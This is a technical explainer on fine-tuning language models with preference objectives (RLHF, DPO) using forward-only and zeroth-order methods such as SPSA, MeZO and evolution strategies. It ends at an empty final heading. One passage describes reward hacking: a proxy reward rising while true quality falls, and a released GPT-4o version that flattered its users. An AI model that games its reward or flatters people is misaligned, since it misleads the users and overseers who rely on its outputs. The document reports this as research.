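# Zeroth-Order and Forward-Only Fine-Tuning of Language Models on Preference Objectives

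## What preference training does and why it normally uses backpropagation

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pre-training fits the network's parameters, usually billions of numbers, to an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Preference training follows, in which people, or other models standing in for them, compare responses to the same prompt, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters so that the model gives more responses like the ones the judges picked.

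The best-known method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as one part of a longer process. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers first teaches the model to respond in a question-and-answer format. Preference training then works on whole responses, mostly teaching style and tastes that are hard to write down as rules.

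Nearly all preference training computes its updates with backpropagation, which needs a lot of memory. Zeroth-order and forward-only methods avoid backpropagation. In the simplest of them, the optimizer runs the model and uses the resulting score to update the parameters. It is unclear whether these methods can perform RLHF, because the training score in RLHF only roughly measures what people want, and a model can raise it in bad ways as well as good ones.

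### Forward passes, gradients and memory

A forward pass runs the model on an input. Layer $i$ computes $y_i = f_i(w_i, y_{i-1})$ from its weights $w_i$ and the previous layer's output $y_{i-1}$. These intermediate outputs are called activations. The loss $L$ is a single number that measures how bad the final output is. In ordinary language-model training, it is minus the log-probability of the correct next token. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter, and moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

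Backpropagation obtains the whole gradient in one sweep from the last layer to the first, applying the chain rule at each layer:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial w_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_{i-1}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial y_{i-1}}$$

The left-hand expression gives the update for layer $i$, and the right-hand one is passed down to layer $i-1$. Because $\partial y_i/\partial w_i$ depends on $y_{i-1}$, every layer's activations must stay in memory until the backward pass uses them. At inference, a layer's output can be discarded as soon as the next layer has used it.

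The gradients and the optimizer also take up memory. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. *ZeRO* (2019), an analysis of training memory, calculates that Adam in mixed precision needs 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks this down as 2 for the weights, 2 for the gradients, 4 for a more precise master copy of the weights and 8 for Adam's averages. Inference needs only the 2 bytes for the weights. A GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters therefore has 3 GB of weights but needs 24 GB to train, not counting activations, and *ZeRO* reports that it cannot be trained on a 32 GB GPU.

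The memory needed for activations grows with batch size and text length. Katti, Sifaou and colleagues (2025) give a formula for it in *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization*. For Llama-2 7B and one text of 2,048 tokens, the result is about 31 GB, in addition to 13 GB for the weights. About 70% of the 31 GB is attention matrices, which newer attention code recomputes instead of storing, so this is a high estimate. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured memory use directly and found that fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model with Adam took 12 times as much as inference. One 80 GB GPU could run a 30-billion-parameter model but train only a 2.7-billion-parameter one.

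Two standard techniques reduce the memory that training needs. Activation checkpointing stores the activations of only some layers and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which takes more time. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices whose product acts as a low-rank change to each weight matrix. These matrices usually contain less than 1% as many parameters as the model. LoRA removes most of the memory needed for gradients and optimizer averages, but the backward pass still has to go through the frozen layers, so most of the activations must still be stored.

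That last point limits the memory saved by training fewer parameters. In tests by Malladi and colleagues, prefix tuning, which like LoRA trains a small number of parameters, still used 6 times as much memory as inference. Katti and colleagues restricted backpropagation to 1% of a small model's weights and reduced memory use by 12 to 13%.

### The stages of RLHF

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning produces this model by training with the next-token loss on prompts paired with good written answers. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model for measuring later drift.

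The next stage fits a reward model, a network that gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Its data are preference pairs: a prompt, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

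A gap of 1 in score means the judge picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma$ of the gap over all pairs. The formula uses only gaps, so the scores have no natural zero, and a reward of 4 from one reward model can't be compared with a reward of 4 from another.

Then comes reinforcement learning. The model, now called the policy $\pi$, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer works towards

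$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's and is zero when the two match. One estimates it by sampling responses from the policy, computing their log-probabilities under both models and averaging the difference. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that this penalty is meant to keep the policy from degenerating into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward model.

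The first work that applied RLHF to language models adjusted the KL penalty's weight, $\beta$, during the run to hit a target KL. Later recipes mostly fix $\beta$ at a small value, and some 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty, according to Lambert in *Lecture 10* of a course built on the textbook. The KL divergence is still worth measuring in a run that does not penalise it.

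A reward arrives only after the policy has sampled a whole text of discrete tokens, so no derivative runs from the score back to the parameters $\theta$. Policy-gradient methods get around this with an identity:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\right]$$

The reward is now a weight, so only the log-probability of the text needs differentiating, which backpropagation handles as usual. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) replaces the raw reward with an advantage, which is how much better the response did than a second trained network, the value model, predicted. PPO also clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities to limit how far one batch can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples several responses to each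 prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1 become advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

All three stages normally use backpropagation, so an experiment that removes it from the reinforcement learning stage may still start from a fine-tuned model and a reward model trained with backpropagation.

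### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the reward model and the reinforcement learning into one loss. The derivation, which Lambert works through in *Lecture 6*, begins by solving the RLHF objective exactly. The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled by a factor $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair and so cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What is left is

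$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each log-ratio is the change in a response's log-probability since the reference model, and $\beta$ times that change serves as the response's reward. The chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's is the margin by which the model favours the chosen response, relative to the reference. $\sigma$ turns this margin into a predicted probability of the human choice, and the negative log penalises confident mistakes heavily. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The gradient raises the log-probability of $y_c$ and lowers that of $y_r$, with most weight on the pairs that these rewards rank wrongly. A larger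 $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so it also falls when both probabilities drop, as long as the rejected response's probability drops faster. This is called likelihood displacement, and Lambert shows it in a training run of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model. Lambert thinks DPO produces a good model but not the best one, partly because it learns from a fixed dataset instead of fresh responses from the model.

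DPO is convenient for training without a backward pass. Evaluating its loss takes only forward passes over existing text, with no generation, and the reference log-probabilities never change, so one can compute them once and store them. Because the loss is fully differentiable, the reason to avoid backpropagation with DPO is memory or hardware.

### Reasons for dropping the backward pass

The usual reason to avoid backpropagation is memory, but the saving depends heavily on the baseline. Malladi and colleagues reported a twelvefold saving for MeZO, their zeroth-order optimizer, which uses about as much memory as inference, but their analysis did not consider checkpointing. Katti and colleagues estimated theoretically that, for a context of 32,768 tokens, the saving is up to 25 times over plain backpropagation and about 5 times over backpropagation with checkpoints. In *Memory Savings at What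 Cost?*, Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LoRA matrices on a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B and measured 11.66 GB for checkpointed backpropagation against 5.99 GB for a zeroth-order method. In *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, Song and Tang (2025) combined checkpoints, LoRA and compressed weights on an iPhone. Their method needed at most 20% more memory than MeZO, which takes 10 to 100 times as many steps as backpropagation. It is fairer to expect a saving of roughly two to five times than twelve, and a careful implementation of backpropagation can shrink it further.

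Hardware is another reason to avoid backpropagation. Some chips and runtimes only do inference, and many deployed models store their weights in 4 bits. *ZO-Act* (2026) targets such cases and tunes a 4-bit Llama-3-8B while its low-bit weights stay frozen. But low-bit weights do not by themselves rule out backpropagation. Panchal and colleagues sent gradients through frozen 4-bit weights to LoRA matrices, as did Song and Tang. The hardware argument therefore applies only where the chip or runtime cannot run a backward pass.

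The reason for avoiding backpropagation that bears most directly on preferences is that some feedback has no derivative. *GRZO* (2026), which presents a zeroth-order optimizer, lists accuracy, F1 and reward signals as objectives outside the first-order pipeline. This is too strong for rewards, since PPO and GRPO routinely optimize them. These methods do need the derivative of the log-probabilities, which a zeroth-order method avoids. Panchal and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that someone with true black-box access to a model often cannot perturb its weights either. That leaves a rather narrow set of users who can change the parameters but cannot differentiate through them.

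"Forward-only" broadly means any training without a backward pass, including MeZO, which compares the loss at two randomly perturbed settings of the parameters, and evolution strategies, which score a population of perturbed models. More narrowly, it means learning rules that replace backpropagation with something other than weight perturbation. For example, *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) carries derivatives forward through the network alongside the activations. This method needs a differentiable loss, so unlike MeZO, it cannot train on a raw reward. It also used 12.21 GB of memory in the Llama comparison by Panchal and colleagues, slightly more than checkpointed backpropagation.

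### What would count as reproducing RLHF

A falling training loss is not enough to show that preference training worked. The obvious test is to measure, on held-out prompts, how often a human or model judge prefers the new model's response to a baseline's, or what reward the response earns. Both measures have known faults. Model judges, for example, favour long answers, so the AlpacaEval and WildBench leaderboards added corrections for length, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9*.

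Training on a reward can also lead to reward hacking, where the model scores well in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, for instance by giving verbose, confident answers that are unhelpful. Unlike overfitting, reward hacking can raise the reward on held-out prompts even as the responses get worse. Detecting it requires a second measure of quality that isn't used in training. In an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which Lambert describes, a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human preferences and labelled the data for smaller proxy models. As the policy trained against a proxy, the proxy's score kept climbing while the gold score peaked and then fell. A similar problem occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users and withdrew it three days later. A reward built from thumbs-up data had outweighed the other signals.

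Reports of these numbers should include the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model. An optimizer that has barely changed the model will show little reward hacking and little damage, but that doesn't make it a better method. A fair comparison matches the methods on reward or KL before comparing anything else.

Retention of other abilities means scores on tasks that the preference data did not cover, such as mathematics or coding. It is closely tied to distance. Lambert reports a study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which KL drift, measured on the new task's data, predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Finally, every method's results vary between runs with the order of the data and the sampled responses. Methods that draw their update directions at random have one more source of noise, so a single good run is weak evidence for them.

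### Three costs called "samples"

Papers on all these methods use "sample" in "sample efficiency" to mean at least three different things: preference labels, generated responses and forward passes. Preference labels are judgments made by people or models, and human labels are expensive. Generated responses are texts that the policy produces during training. RLHF can generate any number of them from a fixed set of labels because the reward model scores them. Forward passes are evaluations of the network, and they are the unit used in theory on zeroth-order methods.

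A method that needs few labelled examples can still need many training steps. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on the same 1,000 labelled examples with Adam and with MeZO. Adam ran for 625 steps, while MeZO ran for 20,000, or 32 times as many, with two forward passes per MeZO step. Neither run involved generating responses for training, and the same would hold for DPO.

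Training against a reward model has different compute requirements. GRPO samples a group of responses for every prompt, and an evolution strategy must generate responses from each perturbed model before it can score that model. Generation is slow because a 500-token response takes about 500 sequential passes, one per token, whereas a single forward pass can compute the log-probability of a finished text of that length.

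## How an update is computed from forward passes alone

Perturbation methods use trial and error instead of a backward pass. They shift all the parameters at once in a random direction, measure how the loss changes, and then move the parameters in that direction if the loss fell or in the opposite direction if it rose.

### The SPSA estimate

Most zeroth-order work on language models builds on simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992. It estimates the gradient of a loss $L$ at the parameters $\theta$ as

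$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta + \epsilon z) - L(\theta - \epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\; z$$

Here $z$ is a list of random numbers, one for each of the model's $d$ parameters and usually drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $\epsilon$ is a small scale such as 0.001. The fraction is the slope of the loss along $z$. Multiplying it by $z$ gives $\hat g$, which has one entry for each parameter. The optimizer uses $\hat g$ wherever it would use the gradient, as in the plain update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \hat g$ with learning rate $\eta$. Both evaluations use the same batch of examples, so the difference between them comes from the perturbation, not the choice of batch.

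Shifting the parameters one at a time would recover the whole gradient, but it would take at least one forward pass per parameter for every update. SPSA takes two passes whatever the size of the model, and pays for this in noise. For small $\epsilon$, the slope along $z$ is close to the sum of $z_j\, \partial L/\partial \theta_j$ over all parameters, so entry $i$ of the estimate is

$$\hat g_i \approx z_i^2\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} + \sum_{j \neq i} z_i z_j\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}$$

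The entries of $z$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, $z_i^2$ is 1 and $z_i z_j$ is 0 for $j \neq i$, so entry $i$ of the estimate averages to the derivative for parameter $i$. *Gradients without Backpropagation* proves this for the exact slope. In a single draw, the $z_i z_j$ terms do not cancel. They add the derivatives of all the other parameters to entry $i$ with random signs, and in a large model their sum is usually much larger than the $z_i^2$ term.

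Malladi and colleagues calculate that the expected squared length of the estimate is $d$ times that of the true gradient when every $z$ has length $\sqrt d$. The squared cosine of the angle between a random $z$ and the gradient averages $1/d$. With a billion parameters, a typical cosine is about 0.00003, so the estimate is also nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Averaging over $n$ directions lowers the factor of $d$ in the squared length to $(d+n-1)/n$ and takes $2n$ forward passes. In brief trials, Malladi and colleagues found that $n = 1$ used forward passes most efficiently.

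Some estimates need less computation because they evaluate the objective only once per step. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that two-point estimates often have better convergence guarantees. When Malladi and colleagues tested a promising one-point method, it also performed worse than SPSA for the same number of forward passes.

For normally distributed $z$, the estimate averages to the exact gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average of $L(\theta + \epsilon z)$ over all $z$. This differs slightly from the gradient of $L$ because, with a finite $\epsilon$, the loss is not quite a straight line between the two points. Cho and Han (2026) derive the smoothed-loss result in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* and point out that it holds even where the original objective jumps. Suppose a model has one parameter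 and answers a question correctly only when $\theta > 0$. At $\theta = -0.0005$, its accuracy and the derivative of its accuracy are both 0, so backpropagation gives no direction for improvement. But with $\epsilon = 0.001$, about 31% of randomly perturbed copies answer correctly, and that share rises as $\theta$ rises, so the smoothed accuracy has a slope that perturbation methods can follow.

### A worked example with the DPO loss

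Take one preference pair, $\beta = 1$, and a toy model with two parameters. Let the DPO margin be $h = \theta_1 - 2\theta_2$. Training starts at $(0,0)$, where $h = 0$ and the loss $-\log \sigma(h)$ is 0.693. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the gradient of this loss for language models. Here it comes to

$$\nabla L = -\sigma(-h)\,\nabla h = -0.5 \times (1, -2) = (-0.5,\ 1)$$

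Gradient descent therefore raises $\theta_1$ and lowers $\theta_2$, and both changes widen the margin. SPSA with $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives the following.

| Direction $z$ | Loss at $+0.1z$ | Loss at $-0.1z$ | Slope along $z$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 0.7444 | 0.6444 | 0.5 | $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ |
| $(1, -1)$ | 0.5544 | 0.8544 | −1.5 | $(-1.5,\ 1.5)$ |
| Average of the two | | | | $(-0.5,\ 1)$ |

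The first direction gives the wrong sign for $\theta_1$. Raising both parameters by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the margin through $\theta_1$ and subtracts 0.2 through $\theta_2$, so the loss rises, and the formula attributes that rise equally to both parameters. The second direction gets both signs right but overshoots. The average of the two estimates is the true gradient. If the entries of $z$ can only be 1 or −1, the remaining directions, $(-1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, repeat the same two estimates, so the average over all possible draws is also the true gradient. The squared lengths of the two estimates are 0.5 and 4.5. Their average, 2.5, is twice the true gradient's squared length of 1.25, which matches the formula of Malladi and colleagues for $d = 2$.

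A step can still lower the loss when the gradient estimate has a wrong sign. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate $(0.5, 0.5)$ moves the model to $(-0.05, -0.05)$ and lowers the loss to 0.668. The true gradient would have lowered it to 0.576.

A smaller perturbation does not reduce the error either, because the error comes from measuring along a single direction and falls only when more directions are used. Cai, Chen and Zhu (2026) write in *AdaMeZO* that the SPSA estimate tends to the gradient as the perturbation shrinks, but this is true only of the estimate's average. In the example, direction $(1,1)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ at every value of $\epsilon$.

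### MeZO

A direct implementation of SPSA has to keep $z$ in memory between its uses, and $z$ is as large as the model. MeZO avoids this with a property of pseudo-random number generators: one that restarts from the same seed produces the same numbers again. The optimizer stores the seed and regenerates $z$ whenever it needs it. One step of MeZO, as Malladi and colleagues set it out, goes like this:

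1. Pick a batch of examples and a random seed $s$.
2. Start the generator from $s$ and add $\epsilon z$ to the parameters, overwriting them in place.
3. Run the model on the batch and record the loss $\ell_+$.
4. Restart the generator from $s$ and subtract $2\epsilon z$, which reverses the perturbation.
5. Run the model on the same batch and record the loss $\ell_-$.
6. Restart from $s$ and add $\epsilon z$, which restores the original parameters.
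7. Compute the slope $(\ell_+ - \ell_-)/2\epsilon$, restart from $s$ a last time, and subtract $\eta$ times the slope times $z$ from the parameters.

The computer never holds a gradient, a second copy of the weights, or the activations of more than the current layer. In practice, the code perturbs a whole weight matrix at a time instead of a single weight because this is faster. This requires extra memory the size of the largest matrix, which is 0.86 GB in a model with 66 billion parameters.

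In tests by Malladi and colleagues, one 80 GB GPU could tune a 30-billion-parameter model with MeZO, but only a 2.7-billion-parameter model with Adam. The larger model's weights alone take up 60 GB. Two such GPUs could tune a 66-billion-parameter model with MeZO, compared with 6.7 billion parameters with Adam. Full fine-tuning of the 30-billion-parameter model with Adam took eight GPUs. These comparisons used texts of about 400 tokens and no activation checkpointing, so they overstate MeZO's memory advantage.

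The seed trick also makes the result of a run very small to store. Each step's seed and slope fully determine its update, and a single master seed can generate all the other seeds. Anyone with the original model can therefore replay the updates without the training data or any forward passes. For 20,000 steps on the 66-billion-parameter model, the master seed and slopes take up less than 0.1 MB, whereas a set of LoRA matrices for the same model takes up 38 MB.

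Adam is harder to combine with MeZO because its two running averages each take as much memory as the weights, which would triple MeZO's memory use. Cai and colleagues instead store the seeds and slopes of the last few steps and rebuild the averages from them, one block of the network at a time. Older steps matter little, since at the usual decay rate of 0.9 the gradient from ten steps back has a weight of about 3.5%. This requires generating more random numbers, but each step still takes only two forward passes.

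*GRZO* aims to reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. In MeZO, all the examples in a batch share one random direction. *GRZO* draws a single random matrix for each layer and flips the signs of its rows and columns differently for each example, so a batch of 16 tests 16 nearly independent directions in the same two forward passes. The noise falls roughly in proportion to the batch size if the examples' gradients all point the same way, but there is no gain if the gradients are at right angles to one another.

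All of these methods assume a model already trained with backpropagation. In *MeZO* (2023), a short account of their method, Malladi and Gao advise against using it to pre-train a model from scratch or to train newly added parts such as a prediction head. This matters for RLHF because a reward model usually starts as a fine-tuned language model with a new linear layer that outputs the score. Training the reward model with MeZO instead of backpropagation would therefore go against their advice. This is less of a concern for the policy, which gains no new parts.

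### Evolution strategies

Most later work on evolution strategies (ES) follows the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues described in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where they trained small networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues simplified this version and applied it to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They started from released instruction-tuned models, which had already been trained with backpropagation.

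In each step, the optimizer draws $N$ random directions $z_1, \dots, z_N$, and the perturbed model $\theta + \epsilon z_i$ answers a set of prompts and earns a reward $R_i$. The optimizer then z-scores the rewards with their mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $s_R$, as GRPO does for the responses to one prompt, and uses the results as weights:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, z_i$$

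The parameters move towards the perturbed models that did better than average and away from those that did worse. Qiu and colleagues used $N = 30$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.0005$ on their main task. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), which compares ES with GRPO, also gives 30 as a typical population and sets the step size $\alpha$ to half of $\epsilon$. Earlier ES work used populations of 10,000 or more on much smaller networks.

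Salimans and colleagues note that their ES estimator, which uses normally distributed perturbations, is also known as SPSA. They evaluate perturbations in mirrored pairs, $+z$ and $-z$. With one such pair and no rescaling of rewards, their update is the same as MeZO's up to a constant. Qiu and colleagues do not use mirrored pairs. They compare each perturbed model's reward with the population mean $\bar R$ instead of with the reward from the opposite perturbation. Cho and Han analyse "ES at scale" as though it used pairs, so their formulas do not apply to it unchanged.

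The constants in the update also differ between papers. The textbook update divides by $\epsilon$, but Qiu and colleagues fold that factor into the learning rate, so their learning rate of 0.0005 corresponds to 0.0000005 in the textbook update. Learning rates for MeZO and ES are therefore not directly comparable.

The z-scoring is a more important difference, because it discards the size of the reward gaps. In the DPO example, with minus the loss as the reward and the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ each evaluated on the plus side only, the losses are 0.7444 and 0.5544. The z-scores of the rewards are therefore −1 and +1, and the average of $A_i z_i$ is $(0, -1)$, which is a fair estimate of the best direction for raising the reward, $(0.5, -1)$. But the result would have been the same if the two losses had differed by a thousandth as much, whereas SPSA's step would have shrunk.

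With 30 models, z-scoring preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards but still removes their overall scale. At the settings of Qiu and colleagues, the random part of one update moves a typical weight by about 0.00009 ($\alpha/\sqrt{30}$), whether the rewards in the population varied a lot or hardly at all. When the rewards differ only by chance, the model still takes a step of that size in a random direction. Cho and Han tested the extreme case, two mirrored pairs and a right-or-wrong reward, on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training collapsed in every setting with z-scoring and in none without it.

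Cho and Han also studied ties, in which two perturbed models receive exactly the same reward and the comparison provides no information. On mathematics problems in batches of 16, about 19% of the mirrored pairs tied for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A reward model's scores are much finer-grained than right or wrong, but ties can still occur. Qiu and colleagues use greedy decoding, always outputting the most probable token, so a perturbation too small to change any token in a response leaves its score unchanged.

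ES can use greedy decoding because it gets its variation from perturbing the weights, whereas PPO and GRPO get theirs by sampling different responses from one model. ES gives each perturbation a single overall score.

ES is easy to spread over many machines because, if every machine has the others' seeds, they need to share only their rewards, one number each, to compute the same update. Salimans and colleagues ran it this way on 1,440 processors. Other evolution strategies adapt the shape of the distribution they sample from as well as its centre. CMA-ES, the best known, tracks how every pair of parameters varies together, which is feasible only for a small set of parameters, such as a selection of singular values of the weight matrices.

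### What the optimizer evaluates

MeZO and ES treat the objective as a black box that returns a number. In preference training, the computation that produces this number varies a great deal.

| Objective | What one evaluation of a perturbed model involves | Usable derivative? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss | One forward pass over the prompt and the written answer, giving the answer's log-probability | Yes |
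| DPO loss | Forward passes over the chosen and the rejected response, combined with stored log-probabilities from the reference model | Yes |
| Reward-model score | Generating a response token by token, then running the reward model on it | Not from the score back to the policy's parameters; PPO and GRPO differentiate log-probabilities instead |
| Direct human comparison | Generating responses from two perturbed models and asking a person which is better | No |

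For the supervised and DPO losses, zeroth-order updates are noisy versions of an available gradient.

Malladi and Gao used MeZO to optimize accuracy and F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, and listed reward-model scores as something it could "potentially" optimize. The KL penalty also needs only forward passes, since the common practice, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, is to subtract $\beta\,(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ from each response's reward. However, this matches the KL divergence only for randomly sampled responses, so an ES run with a proper KL penalty has to give up deterministic evaluation or generate a second set of responses.

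Direct human comparison is the most appealing option in principle because it would remove the reward model and its errors, but it requires too many judgments. Stored preference pairs cannot be reused, since they compare fixed texts and the perturbed models generate new ones. Even with only one new comparison per step, a run of MeZO's usual 20,000 steps would need 20,000 judgments. Each judgment shows only which response was preferred, so it gives the update a sign but no size, which is the setting for one-bit comparison estimates. Two models that differ by a perturbation of 0.001 may well also generate almost the same response, leaving the judge little basis for a preference.

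### Forward gradients

The forward gradient gets the slope along a random direction by calculus, where SPSA measures it with two evaluations. It relies on forward-mode automatic differentiation, which computes, next to each activation, the rate at which that activation changes as the parameters move along $z$. In the notation used above for backpropagation, with $z^{(i)}$ for the part of $z$ that belongs to layer $i$, each layer computes

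$$\dot y_i = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial w_i}\, z^{(i)} + \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial y_{i-1}}\, \dot y_{i-1}$$

The first term is the change from the layer's own weights, and the second passes on the change from earlier layers. At the input $\dot y_0 = 0$, and at the output the same rule gives $\nabla L \cdot z$, the exact slope of the loss along $z$. Multiplying this slope by $z$ gives the forward gradient, $(\nabla L \cdot z)\,z$. The computation runs from the first layer to the last, so activations don't need to be stored for a backward pass.

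The forward gradient is the limit of the SPSA estimate as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. It removes the error from using a finite step, which was not the main problem. In the DPO example, the forward gradient along $(1,1)$ is still $(0.5, 0.5)$, with the same wrong sign. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) describes the forward gradient as a projection of the true gradient onto a single line. It is never more than 90 degrees from the true gradient, so a small enough step against it lowers the loss unless the slope along that line is zero. However, its variance grows with the number of parameters. Wang, Markou and Campbell (2025), in *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation*, report that existing methods of this kind scale poorly beyond small networks for that reason, and that attempts to reduce the variance have introduced substantial bias.

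The method's time per step compares well with that of backpropagation. According to *Gradients without Backpropagation*, forward mode usually takes 1 to 3 times as long as running the function, while reverse mode, which includes backpropagation, takes 5 to 10 times as long. Memory use is less favourable. Malladi and colleagues report that the procedure needs slightly more than twice as much memory as inference because $z$ has to stay on the GPU. This is partly a software limitation. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), a benchmark study, notes that one could regenerate each layer's part of $z$ on demand, as MeZO does, but that PyTorch's built-in forward mode did not support this.

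Preference pairs pose no difficulty for forward gradients. The optimizer would run the chosen and the rejected response through the model with the same $z$, obtain the slope of each response's log-probability, and combine the two:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} \cdot z = -\beta\, \sigma(-h)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\cdot z - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\cdot z\big]$$

Besides the forward passes, the update requires only the stored reference log-probabilities, which DPO needs anyway. A reward-model score could enter only as a weight on the slope of a sampled response's log-probability, as in PPO and GRPO.

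### The Forward-Forward rule

Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm, from 2022, departs further from ordinary training. It has no overall loss and no random perturbation of the weights. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) describes it as two forward passes, a positive one on real data and a negative one on corrupted or synthetic data. Each layer has its own objective, which is to produce high "goodness" on the positive pass and low goodness on the negative one. Goodness $g$ is typically the sum of the layer's squared activations. *The Trifecta* (2023) writes the objective for one layer, with a threshold $\tau$, as

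$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,\tau - g_{\mathrm{pos}}}\big) + \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,g_{\mathrm{neg}} - \tau}\big)$$

The first term is small when positive data score well above the threshold, and the second when negative data score well below it.

Each layer uses only its own derivatives and passes none to other layers. For a unit with output $y_j = \max(0, w_j \cdot x)$, the derivative of $y_j^2$ with respect to the weight on input $x_k$ is $2 y_j x_k$, and both $y_j$ and $x_k$ are available during the forward pass. Each layer scales its activations to a fixed length before passing them on. Otherwise, as *Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) explains, the next layer could separate positive from negative data by length alone and would learn nothing new.

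A preference pair could supply the prompt and chosen response as positive data and the prompt and rejected response as negative data. The threshold fits such pairs badly because it treats every rejected response as bad in itself, when the judge only found it worse than the alternative and might well prefer it to a weaker response. *Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* describes a variant called SymBa, which compares the two goodness values directly and trains the layer to widen the gap. Putting that gap into the Bradley-Terry formula would give each layer the loss $-\log \sigma(g_c - g_r)$, which has the same form as the loss for training a reward model. The goodness would also have to be averaged over tokens, since a sum tends to grow with the length of the response.

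Even then the result would be a kind of reward model, which would score finished texts but not by itself generate better ones. To do what DPO does, Forward-Forward training would need some link from goodness to next-token probabilities and some counterpart to the reference model to limit drift. It would also have to work on a network pre-trained by backpropagation without any such layer-by-layer objective. The test results that *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation* quotes for the original rule are for classifying small images of handwritten digits and clothing, a very different task from fine-tuning a language model.

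## What theory says about the number of evaluations needed

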